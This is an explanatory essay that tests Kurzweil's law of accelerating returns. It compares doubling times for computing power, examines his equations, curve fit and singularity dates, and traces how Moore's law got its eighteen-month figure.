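# Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns: does computing power double every year or every eighteen months, and what does the difference do to his singularity dates?

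## What does it mean for computing power to double?

The law of accelerating returns is the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil's thesis that technology improves exponentially, because people use each generation of tools to build the next, and that the rate of improvement is itself rising. Much of the evidence comes from computing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that the computing speed a dollar buys had come to double every year. The more familiar figure of eighteen months is usually called Moore's law, after an observation Gordon Moore made in 1965 about the number of components on a chip.

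The two figures differ by only six months, but growth compounds. In ten years, a quantity grows 1,024-fold if it doubles every year, about 100-fold if it doubles every eighteen months, and 32-fold if it doubles every two years. After forty years, yearly doubling is ahead of eighteen-month doubling by a factor of about 10,000. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, the technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi compared doubling every year with doubling every three years, also over forty years, and found a gap of eight orders of magnitude. A buyer at the slower rate would need 100 million chips to get the transistors that one chip holds at the faster rate. The economist Arnold Kling, commenting on Tuomi's work, called a difference of this kind "very significant" for long-term predictions such as Kurzweil's.

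Kurzweil predicts a "singularity", technological change so fast and deep that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He expects it to come from intelligence that improves itself, as minds running on faster hardware design hardware that is faster still. His forecast starts from hardware. He estimates how many calculations per second (cps) a human brain performs, looks up how many $1,000 buys today, and works out when $1,000 will buy as many as the brain performs. The wait is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the doubling time. If computing has to become 1,000 times cheaper, it needs about ten doublings, which take ten years at Kurzweil's pace of one a year, fifteen years if each takes the familiar eighteen months, and twenty if each takes two years.

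### From percentages to doubling times

A doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to become twice as large. Most sources give a yearly percentage instead, so it helps to be able to convert. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year has grown by a factor of (1 + g)^T after T years. Setting that factor equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g) = 0.693 / r,

where r = ln(1 + g) is the logarithmic growth rate, the r in e^(rt). In the other direction, g = 2^(1/T) − 1.

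According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years, which is the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) divided by that of 1.49 (0.399). The shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage gives 1.4 years, which is too short because the shortcut works well only for slow growth.

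A doubling time is also an average over whatever years the analyst picks. In the series behind that 49%, Epoch AI found growth of only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, which is a doubling time of twelve years. After that, the series roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

Economists who study computers tend to report how fast the price of a given amount of computing falls. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, cites early studies that found declines of 15 to 30% a year and later ones that found 25 to 45%. A percentage fall in price produces a larger percentage rise in what a dollar buys. If the price drops by 32% in a year, a dollar buys 1/0.68 = 1.47 times as much computing. At that rate, the amount a dollar buys doubles in under 22 months, whereas growth of 32% a year would take 30 months to double it. A 50% fall doubles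 it in one year. If the price falls by a fraction d each year, the doubling time in years is T = ln 2 / −ln(1 − d).

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Same pace as a price fall per year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 50% | 1,024-fold |
| 18 months | 59% | 37% | about 100-fold |
| 24 months | 41% | 29% | 32-fold |
| 36 months | 26% | 21% | 10-fold |

Tuomi mistakenly converts price falls of 20 and 30% a year into halving times of 45 and 32 months, which are the doubling times for rises of 20 and 30%. The correct halving times are 37 and 23 months. For desktop computers in the late 1990s, the error reverses the result. Tuomi cites a fall of 41% a year and gives a halving time of 24 months, which is slower than the eighteen months he is disputing. The correct figure is just under 16 months, which is faster. He also cites a much lower estimate, 17% a year for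 nearly the same period, so the correction does not settle who was right about prices.

### Five quantities with one name

The doubling time of computing power depends on what is being measured. People use the term for at least five things: the number of components on a chip, the speed of one chip, the amount of computing a dollar buys (price-performance), the total computing capacity installed in the world, and the amount of computing used for one task.

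A made-up example shows how differently these measures can grow in a single year. Last year's best chip had 10 billion components, performed 100 units of calculation per second and cost $1,000. This year's has 14 billion components and costs $900, but many of the extra components are memory, so its speed rises only to 130 units per second. Users own 1,000 of the old chips, keep them all running and buy 1,000 of the new ones. Last year's largest job ran on 100 old chips for 30 days, and this year's runs on 200 new chips for 60 days.

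| Quantity | Growth in the year | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | 1.4-fold | 25 months |
| Speed of one chip | 1.3-fold | 32 months |
| Price-performance | 1.44-fold | 23 months |
| Total computing installed | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Computing used for the largest task | 5.2-fold | 5 months |

Someone could use this table to argue that computing power doubles every five months, or that it takes more than two and a half years.

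Real doubling times for AI hardware vary about as widely. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that the speed of individual AI chips grew 36% a year. Price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, as worked out above. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, so it doubled in under eight months. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing used to train a leading language model has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. These figures cover different years, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of years alone does not explain differences this large.

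Higher spending explains much of the gap. Buyers can add computing faster than chips improve if they spend more, as they did in 2025. The largest cloud companies raised their capital spending by about 70% that year, while AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective per year, according to Epoch AI. A single developer can increase the computing it uses for training even faster for a while, by using a larger share of the chips and running them for longer. Kurzweil's claim is about how fast computing gets cheaper, and the short doubling times for installed computing and for training are not evidence that it gets cheaper at that rate.

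Kurzweil chose to measure price-performance, or speed per dollar, because he argues that component counts leave out much of the ingenuity in a computer, such as working on several instructions at once or keeping frequently used data close to the processor. Speed per dollar, he argues, includes all of it. This measure also gives a shorter doubling time. In his account, Moore found that chipmakers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every 24 months. The smaller circuits also ran twice as fast, so computing power quadrupled in those 24 months, which is a doubling every year. The same chips can therefore double their component count every two years and their computing power every year, provided that speed really does rise as fast as the component count.

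The obvious measure of a chip's speed, the frequency of its internal clock, can be badly misleading. Tuomi points out that the Intel 8088, a chip in early personal computers, needed about twelve clock ticks for an average instruction, while chips of around 2002 could complete three or more instructions per tick. Modern figures mostly use the peak rate of operations on the maker's specification sheet, but real programs often fall well short of it.

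### Constant, shrinking and vanishing doubling times

Even after we choose which quantity to measure, its doubling time may change. If the quantity grows exponentially, the doubling time stays the same. Savings at a fixed rate of interest take as long to grow from $1,000 to $2,000 as from $1 million to $2 million, and their growth is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis.

In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the rate doubles every twenty years, a doubling time of two years becomes one year, then six months, then three months. The doubling time never reaches zero, and the quantity is finite on every date. Kurzweil thinks computing has grown like this. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers on a logarithmic chart, and the line curved upwards. By his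 figures, speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

Whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks can matter more than how long it is now. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* extrapolates from data through 2023 under both assumptions. Computing becomes roughly 10 times cheaper by 2030 if the doubling time stays constant, and closer to 1,000 times cheaper if it shrinks.

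A finite-time singularity is a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, and its doubling time falls all the way to zero. The classic example concerns people. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, fitted such a curve to some two dozen estimates of world population since the time of Christ, and it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives the equation behind it:

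dN/dt = aN^(1+k).

With k = 0, growth is proportional to the population N, and the curve is an ordinary exponential. The data gave a k of about 1, so growth was roughly proportional to the square of the population. One possible explanation, given in Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007), is that larger populations contain more inventors, whose technology supports still larger populations. For k = 1, the solution is N = 1/(a(t₀ − t)), where t₀ is the fatal date, and N doubles every time the years remaining halve. With a century to go, the next doubling takes 50 years, the one after 25, then 12.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into the hundred years.

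Heinz von Foerster used the equation to make a point about growth, as Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported. He did not believe that the population would become infinite. The Friday has now passed, and the newer population figures in *End of the world in 2026?* diverge from the curve around 2000. The curve had fitted nearly two thousand years of estimates and some decades of later growth before it failed, which is a reason to be wary of extending any accelerating curve merely because it fits past data.

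Researchers disagree about how easily feedback produces a true infinity. In the equation above, any k greater than zero is enough. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, similarly found that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in the models he reviewed. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that infinity is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. He shows that growth cannot become infinite at a particular date unless the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. If designing and building a new generation of chips always takes at least a few months, only so many generations fit before any given date, however much each improves on the last. Ord also describes a class of growth, which includes double exponential growth, that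 is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

Kurzweil's singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense, and he has never said that it was. Growth rates, he wrote in 2001, "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) explained that he had taken the word from the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see. He also agreed with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere along the curve. The curve alone therefore doesn't determine a date for the singularity. Von Foerster could calculate the date of his doomsday directly from his equation, but Kurzweil has to choose a level separately, such as the capacity of a human brain, and estimate when the curve will cross it.

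## What does Kurzweil claim, and how does his model work?

Kurzweil set out the law of accelerating returns in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Under the law, time speeds up exponentially as order increases, meaning that "the time interval between salient events grows shorter as time passes" (quoted in Goodreads' *The Age of Spiritual Machines Quotes*). The book gave doubling times of three years, two years and twelve months for the speed of computers. Two years later he gave nearly the same numbers for speed per dollar.

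Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, defined "order" as information that fits a purpose. A genome has more order the better it helps an organism survive, and a stock-trading program has more order the more money it makes. Adding data to either one does not necessarily increase its order.

Kurzweil argues that order builds up faster and faster because of two feedback loops. In the first, people use the products of each stage to make the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but they now design chips on workstations that work out many of the details. In the second, people spend more on developing computing as it becomes more cost-effective. He credits the first loop with exponential growth and the second with the rise in the growth rate.

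Kurzweil treats computing as only one case of the law. He traces the same acceleration from the first cells, which took billions of years to evolve, to the World Wide Web, which spread within a few years. In the 2001 essay, he estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will amount to about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The arithmetic roughly works. If each decade counts at the rate reached by its end, the first brings 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. Letting the rate rise smoothly gives about 14,800. But nobody has a unit for a "year of progress", whereas calculations per second per dollar can be looked up and plotted, so computing has to supply most of the evidence for the law.

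### Forty-nine machines, five paradigms

According to *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil had expected the machines on his chart to form a straight line. He described the 49 machines in the 2001 essay as "famous", which is an odd way to choose a sample, because a machine may be famous for being unusually fast, unusually cheap or simply early. If the mix of reasons changed over the century, the slope of the line would change with it. The data on the machines also came from many places. The source list for the later version of the chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, includes hobbyists' online chronologies, magazine articles, histories of computing and a table of processors by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

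Kurzweil divides the machines into five "paradigms", meaning basic methods of building a computer:

- electromechanical calculators, such as those that processed the 1890 US census;
- relay machines, such as the one British codebreakers used in the Second World War;
- vacuum-tube computers, such as the one with which the broadcaster CBS predicted Eisenhower's election;
- transistor machines, which engineers used in the first space launches;
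- integrated circuits, the only paradigm to which Moore's law applies.

Each paradigm follows an S-curve. Progress is slow while the method is new, then rapid, and then levels off as the method nears its limits. At that stage, investors put money into alternatives, one of which is usually already used in some niche. In the 1950s, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they couldn't make them any smaller and still hold a vacuum. By about 1960, transistors had a strong market in portable radios. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that Moore's law would end no later than 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would follow as the sixth paradigm.

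However, a chain of S-curves does not have to add up to an exponential. Suppose that each paradigm lasts twenty years and makes computing about 1,000 times cheaper, which is ten doublings. The doubling time then averages two years while the chain continues. For it to shrink, later paradigms have to take less time or produce more doublings. If a successor arrives ten years late, the curve stays flat for ten years. Kurzweil bases his claim that successors arrive on time on four past cases.

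Critics often object that exponential growth ends when resources run out, as when rabbits reach a new continent and multiply until the food is gone. Kurzweil replies that technology has two main resources, the order it has already accumulated and the variety of its surroundings, and that both are relatively unbounded. He thinks physical limits on computing will not matter for a century or more. His reply is fair for ideas but weaker for money, which the second feedback loop also needs, because spending on computing cannot grow faster than the economy forever.

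### The equations

Kurzweil's mathematical model is short. The clearest version is *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. It has two main variables. V is the power of computing, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = c₁W.

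Knowledge, in turn, grows at a speed proportional to computing power, since better computers help people design better computers:

dW/dt = c₂V.

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. The more knowledge there is, the faster it grows, and the solution is an ordinary exponential,

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t).

V grows in the same way, with a constant doubling time of 0.693/(c₁c₂), so this first feedback loop cannot produce a line that bends upwards on a logarithmic chart.

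To get the bend, Kurzweil adds spending on computing, N, and assumes that it grows exponentially too: N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to all the computing that people buy, which is spending multiplied by what each dollar gets:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W.

Dividing both sides by W leaves the growth rate of knowledge on the left and c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) on the right. The growth rate is therefore itself growing exponentially, at the rate c₄. Integrating gives

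W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)],

a double exponential. If spending ever stopped growing, the growth rate would stop rising and the model would fall back to a constant doubling time.

The 2001 essay presents the same idea but contains an algebra error. Its final formula has the form V = a(b^(ct))^(dt). Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this equals a·b^(cdt²), and its growth rate rises linearly, not exponentially. Kurzweil still called it a double exponential. The 2005 appendix gives the correct form.

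### Which steps are assumptions?

Kurzweil's equation V = c₁W makes computing power (V) proportional to knowledge about designing and building computers (W). He calls this conservative because innovations tend to multiply each other's effects. A better circuit and a better processor design each speed up a computer by some factor, and the two factors multiply. But nobody measures W, and if it means "whatever is proportional to computing power", the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing.

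The prediction comes from the second equation, which says that a given percentage improvement never gets harder to achieve. Computers a thousand times as powerful add knowledge a thousand times as fast, and that is exactly enough to keep the percentage growth constant. It is a very particular assumption. In the more general equation

dW/dt = cW^a,

an exponential results only if a is exactly 1. If a is one half, because discoveries become harder as the easy ones run out, knowledge grows with the square of time and the doubling time keeps getting longer. If a is greater than 1, W becomes infinite on a definite date, as von Foerster's population did.

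In the appendix, Kurzweil considers values above 1 but rejects them because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential matches the trends so far. He does not discuss values below 1. This omission is awkward because those values mean diminishing returns, which a sceptic would expect.

The spending term adds further assumptions. In the equation, a dollar spent on a computer for payroll or games adds as much to knowledge of computer design as a dollar spent on a chip designer's workstation. The equation also assumes that doubling spending doubles the pace of discovery, with no waste from teams that duplicate each other's work. It omits human researchers and the five paradigms.

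Kurzweil also derives the double exponential without relying on spending. He argues that the value of a network with n members grows in proportion to n log n, because each member gains a little whenever the network expands. Applying this to knowledge (W), he writes dW/dt = W + W ln W, whose solutions are double exponentials. The growth rate is 1 + ln W, so it rises as knowledge accumulates. But the network argument is about how useful a network is to its members, and he gives no separate reason why the speed of discovery should follow the same formula.

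### The fitted curve

Kurzweil also fitted a curve to his twentieth-century machines. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

S = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00).

The 3.4 appears in the appendix as 20.40/6.00. In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, so $1,000 buys one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 the exponent is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, so $1,000 buys 2.5 billion calculations per second.

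The doubling time comes from differentiating the exponent. It falls by a factor of 3.4 each century:

T = 4.10 / 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) years.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 0.9 years |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 0.7 years |

His three-two-one summary is fairly accurate for the first two periods, when the curve's doubling time averages 2.8 years (1910 to 1950) and 2.0 years (1950 to 1966). "Every year" is less accurate, because the average for the 1990s is about fifteen months and the curve does not reach twelve months until 2015. Kurzweil wrote in one passage of the 2001 essay that the doubling time in the 1990s was "close to" a year, but he leaves out that qualification in most of his other statements.

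As a forecast, though, yearly doubling stays close to the curve for a while. *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005) predicts growth by a factor of a thousand in ten years, a million in twenty and a billion in thirty. The curve gives about four billion over the thirty years from 2005. After that the two diverge, and the later dates on Kurzweil's list depend on the curve's faster growth.

### Does the mechanism explain the curve?

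The fitted curve has the same mathematical form as the spending model, but this alone doesn't show that the model explains the data, because the numbers can still differ. In the model, the growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to spending, so if spending rises by 18% in a year, the growth rate also rises by 18%. In the fitted curve, the growth rate rises by only 1.2% a year and takes 57 years to double.

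Spending rose much faster than that. Worldwide chip sales grew by about 18% a year from 1958 to 2002, a total increase of more than 1,400-fold. According to the model, the growth rate should have increased by the same factor. The fitted doubling time was two years in 1958, so by 2002 computing power per dollar should have been doubling every twelve hours. On the fitted curve, it was doubling every fourteen months.

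Chip sales are only a stand-in for N, and part of their growth is inflation, but the model fails even after correcting for this. If spending had grown by only 5% a year, the model would still put the doubling time at under three months by 2002. The fit is consistent with 18% growth only if computing's growth rate rises with roughly the 0.07th power of spending. Ten times the money would then make computing improve about 19% faster, rather than ten times faster.

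The second feedback loop, as Kurzweil writes it, is far too strong. He could weaken it by adding diminishing returns, but he would have to estimate their strength from the same data, so the equations would no longer be a reason to expect the observed curve. The curve is better understood as a description of 49 machines that uses three adjustable numbers. Testing whether it continues requires data from later machines.

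### Dates for one brain and for all of them

Kurzweil had used this kind of reasoning in the 1980s to predict when a computer would beat the world chess champion. He looked at how many moves ahead a program must search to play at that level and how fast special-purpose computers were improving, and concluded that it would happen in 1998. It happened in 1997. Chess suits the method unusually well, because a faster machine running the same search program plays better. To apply the method to the brain, he first had to estimate how much computing the brain does.

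In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Ten billion such brains, his round number for humanity, make 2 × 10^26. Reading across from the curve, he listed these dates:

| What the money buys | For $1,000 | For one cent |
|---|---|---|
| The capacity of one human brain | about 2023 | about 2037 |
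| The capacity of all human brains | about 2049 | about 2059 |

A fall in price from $1,000 to one cent is a factor of 100,000, which takes 16.6 doublings of computing power per dollar. Kurzweil's dates imply that each doubling takes ten months between 2023 and 2037 and just over seven months between 2049 and 2059, so they assume faster growth than a doubling every year.

In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil lowered his estimate for one brain to 10^16, which he thought was enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. He kept the dates of 2023, 2037 and 2049, which is consistent because halving the target moves them earlier by only one doubling, or less than a year. He also gave a figure of 10^19 for simulating the details of every neuron and connection, a level that $1,000 reaches in 2031 on the curve. This is what he means when he says that even large errors about the brain shift the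 prediction by relatively few years.

His less formal statements tend to give earlier dates. In the text of the 2001 essay he expected personal computers to match a brain by around 2020, and in the 2005 questions and answers he again gave 2020 for 10^16 calculations per second at around $1,000. The curve reaches only about a tenth of that in 2020. The dates differ by three years, which is small for such forecasts, but a reader who wants to check the prediction has to choose a version.

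Kurzweil noted in 2001 that his data for 2000 and later assume calculations that imitate connections between neurons. He thought these would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculations, especially on circuits that mix digital and analog methods as the brain does. He estimated that a factor of 100 equaled about six years of progress at the time, and would equal less later on.

It is unclear where this allowance enters the model. The published formula runs smoothly through 2000 with no extra factor, Kurzweil presents it as a match to twentieth-century data, and it gives all his dates without adjustment. If the curve after 2000 already includes the allowance, ordinary computing should reach the level of one brain for $1,000 nearly six years after 2023. This matters for judging the forecast because Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* finds that Kurzweil's own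 data for 2023 fall short of it by the same two orders of magnitude.

### Why 2045?

Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is not in the table. He sets it in the hardware chapter (chapter 3) of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), under the heading "Setting a Date for the Singularity". AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructs his argument from the book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

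Kurzweil's calculation starts with the world's annual spending on computation, which he put at more than $100 billion and expected to reach $1 trillion by 2030. A trillion dollars is a billion purchases of $1,000. He estimated that each of those purchases would buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, so one year's new computers would together perform at least 10^26 calculations per second, his estimate for all living human brains. He did not count this as the singularity, because he thought it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough.

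By the mid-2040s, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second, the capacity of all human brains. Spending a trillion dollars a year would then add a billion times that capacity annually. This is the basis for his statement, in his questions and answers, that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". A review on the website Fourmilab also gives 2045 as the date for both the $1,000 price and the billionfold total.

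The fitted curve in the same book gives a later date, with $1,000 buying 10^26 calculations per second in 2049. In 2045 the curve is still short of that by a factor of 40. The early-2030s figure of 10^17 does not fit the curve well either. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes 30 doublings, which would have to take five months each to fit between about 2032 and 2045. The curve's doubling time over those years is eight to ten months. AI Impacts reports a range of 10^26 to 10^29 for yearly output in the early 2030s, and the upper end fits the curve much better. Still, 2045 looks like a rounded judgement about the middle of the 2040s rather than a date calculated from an equation.

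AI Impacts raises the deeper problem that a billion seems arbitrary. If machines that match all of humanity appear every year from the early 2030s, it is unclear why the profound disruption should wait until the mid-2040s. A billion might work as an upper bound, a level by which something drastic should surely have happened, but it does not identify the year when that happens. On the fitted curve, with the same spending, replacing the billion with a million would make the date seven years earlier.

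AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares one year's production of computers with the existing stock of brains, when he should compare stock with stock. This objection matters less because, at the doubling times he expects for the 2040s, most of the capacity in use would be less than a year old. With constant spending, the whole stock would be about 1.6 times the latest year's output even if nobody discarded a computer, and the correction would move the date by about half a year.

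Kurzweil agrees that hardware alone is not enough. He expects researchers to develop the software by studying the brain, in time for machines to pass for human in conversation by 2029. AI Impacts notes that he describes this research as growing exponentially but does not measure it against the hardware schedule.

### What changed by 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both dates, 2029 and 2045, but gives a longer doubling time. He writes that the price-performance of computing doubles "about every sixteen months", and that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, when the previous book came out. The two figures agree, since 11,200-fold growth is 13.5 doublings, which over eighteen years is one every sixteen months. His old curve gives growth of about 220,000-fold over the same period.

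The chart is also new. It plots the best price-performance achieved from 1939 to 2023, whereas the earlier chart plotted famous machines. Kurzweil describes it as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means the doubling time is roughly constant. He starts in 1939 to keep the machines comparable, and says that rougher figures extend the trend back to the 1880s. Starting in 1939 also leaves out the decades in which his old curve rose most slowly.

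His other recent figures support the same conclusion. In a 2024 TED talk, which The Singju Post transcribed, he put the 1939 machine at 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar, a Google computer at 130 billion, and a recent Nvidia chip at half a trillion. The book says a dollar buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing as it did in 1959. If the Google computer is the 2023 machine at the end of his chart, these numbers give the following averages.

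| Period | Growth per dollar | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–2023 | 19 quadrillion-fold | 19 months |
| 1959–2023 | 1.6 trillion-fold | 19 months |
| 2005–2023 | 11,200-fold | 16 months |
| 1939–2024, with the Nvidia chip | 75 quadrillion-fold | 18 months |

The doubling time shortens a little here, but far less than a fall from three years to one. Kurzweil's own long-run average is now about eighteen months, a figure he said for years was too slow. He still sometimes implies a faster rate. In a March 2025 speech in Barcelona, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), a web page that collects his talks, he repeated the 75-quadrillion-fold increase and then referred to a "50% annual deflation rate" in information technology, which would mean a doubling every year.

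The longer doubling time has not changed Kurzweil's date for the singularity. In 2024, the NZ Herald reported that he presented the chart as the reason humanity was only twenty years away from it. But his definition has changed. In 2005, he defined the singularity as the point when one year's production of machine intelligence would equal a billion times all human intelligence. In his 2024 book, it comes when people connect their brains to computers and expand their own intelligence millions of times. The newer definition is about what each person gains, and meeting it depends on brain implants as well as the price of computing.

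In an October 2024 interview, also on the *Ray Kurzweil* page, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked Kurzweil why the singularity would not come until 2045 if AI can do everything any human can by 2029 and its power doubles so quickly. Kurzweil answered that machines of human ability would be like having more humans, which is remarkable but not a singularity, and that merging with them would take longer. He gave no figure for calculations per second. In the Barcelona speech five months later, he repeated the 2045 date and called it "a conservative estimate".

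## Where does the figure of eighteen months come from?

The figure comes from David House, an executive at the chipmaker Intel, who estimated that chip performance would double every eighteen months. Gordon Moore, one of Intel's founders, made forecasts about the number of components on a chip. In 1965 he expected it to double every year, and in 1975 he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years. Writers later applied House's figure to the number of components and credited the result to Moore.

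### The cheapest chip

In 1965 Moore was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, and most integrated circuits went into expensive equipment such as missiles. He wanted to show that they would make electronics cheap. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) starts from the cost of a single component. Making and packaging a simple chip costs about the same whether it holds five components or ten, so each component gets cheaper as the maker adds more. But a larger circuit is more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it, and the cost of the discarded chips adds to the cost of the working ones. Past a certain size, this waste outweighs the saving. A graph of cost per component against the number of components is therefore U-shaped, with the cheapest design at the bottom.

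A simple model shows why the bottom of the U moves. Suppose a chip costs C to make, holds n components and has one fatal flaw per m components on average, so that it works with probability e^(−n/m). The cost per working component is then

(C/n) e^(n/m),

which is lowest when n = m. If manufacturers halve the frequency of flaws, the cheapest chip has twice as many components, and each one costs half as much.

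Moore put the number of components in the cheapest circuit of 1965 at 50. He estimated that this number had roughly doubled every year and saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He also calculated that 65,000 components would fit on about a quarter of a square inch of silicon, since existing methods could place a quarter of a million on a square inch.

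According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964. In a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, he said that precision had not mattered for his argument that complex chips would become the cheapest way to buy components.

### The revision of 1975

Ten years later, Moore went back to see what had produced the growth. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, compared the first flat transistor of 1959 with a memory chip that Intel was about to introduce, and divided the increase among three causes. Chips had become larger, the lines on them had become finer, and designers had learned to waste less of the surface on insulation and wiring. He called the last of these "circuit and device cleverness" and calculated it as whatever growth the other two left unexplained. The three factors multiply,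 so their doublings add up:

| Cause | Growth, 1959–1975 | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 | 3.7 years |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 5.0 | 3.2 years |
| Cleverer design | about 100-fold | 6.6 | 2.4 years |
| All three | about 65,000-fold | 16 | 1 year |

Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep getting finer at the same pace, but he thought cleverness in design, the largest of the three factors, could add at most another factor of four. The new memory chip, a charge-coupled device (CCD), stores data as small amounts of electric charge and passes them from one location to the next. Its components need no individual contacts, so designers can pack them almost as tightly as the lines allow. He therefore forecast that growth would slow over the next few years, to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. His figures imply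 a slightly faster pace, because larger chips and finer lines together had supplied 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 21 months.

The CCD memories failed because natural background radiation disturbed the stored charge, and Tuomi reports that Intel sold the chip for only a few months before stopping production. Moore had expected the last gains from cleverness to keep growth fast until about 1980, but they never arrived in that form. The doubling time lengthened to about two years almost at once. Moore was right about the new rate, but chips of the late 1970s held fewer components than he had predicted. But in *Moore's Law extended*, an interview with the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest, he said that the industry had doubled every eighteen months "for a while" and that growth had not slowed as quickly as he expected. Eighteen months may therefore have briefly been true of components,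 but Moore never forecast it.

### A slowdown or a corrected estimate?

Moore told Scientific American that he had predicted a change from doubling every year to doubling every two years. His 1975 paper supports this, because he opens it by stating that complexity had doubled roughly every year since the first integrated circuits and applies the new rate only to the future. Kurzweil instead treats the two-year figure as a correction, as if Moore had misjudged a steady pace in 1965 and got it right in 1975.

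A weak point in Moore's evidence for the yearly rate is his component count for the CCD chip. Tuomi notes that the chip stored 16,384 bits, but Moore plotted it at roughly 32,000 components and then calculated as though it had about 64,000. Which count is used hardly affects the result. Starting from one transistor in 1959, the three counts give doubling times of 13.7, 12.8 and 12 months. Even the 4,500 transistors in Intel's 8080 processor imply a doubling every 16 months. If the count had doubled every two years since 1959, the most complex chip of 1975 would have had 256 components.

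The 1975 revision was therefore a slowdown. The best argument for calling it a correction is that Moore also changed what he was counting. Tuomi points out that Moore followed the chip with the cheapest components in 1965 and the most complex chip on the market in 1975. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* attributes the revision to a different change, from dense memory chips to less dense processors. Moore's paper does not give that reason, and instead cites the approaching limit to what cleverness could contribute, which would slow real growth.

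During the integrated-circuit paradigm, the doubling time for components went from one year to two, which is awkward for Kurzweil's thesis that doubling times shrink. He measures speed per dollar, so the slowdown does not refute him, but faster circuits or lower prices then have to make up the difference.

### Why the law seemed so accurate

Moore's law owes part of its reputation to changes of this kind, because people redefined it whenever the industry changed and credited each new version with the record of the previous one. In 1965 integrated circuits competed with separate components that workers wired together, so the natural question was which circuit had the cheapest components. By 1975 chips were doing jobs that separate components could not, and Moore asked how complex a chip could be. In the following decades, people tested the law on memory chips and then on processors, which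 they often compared by speed.

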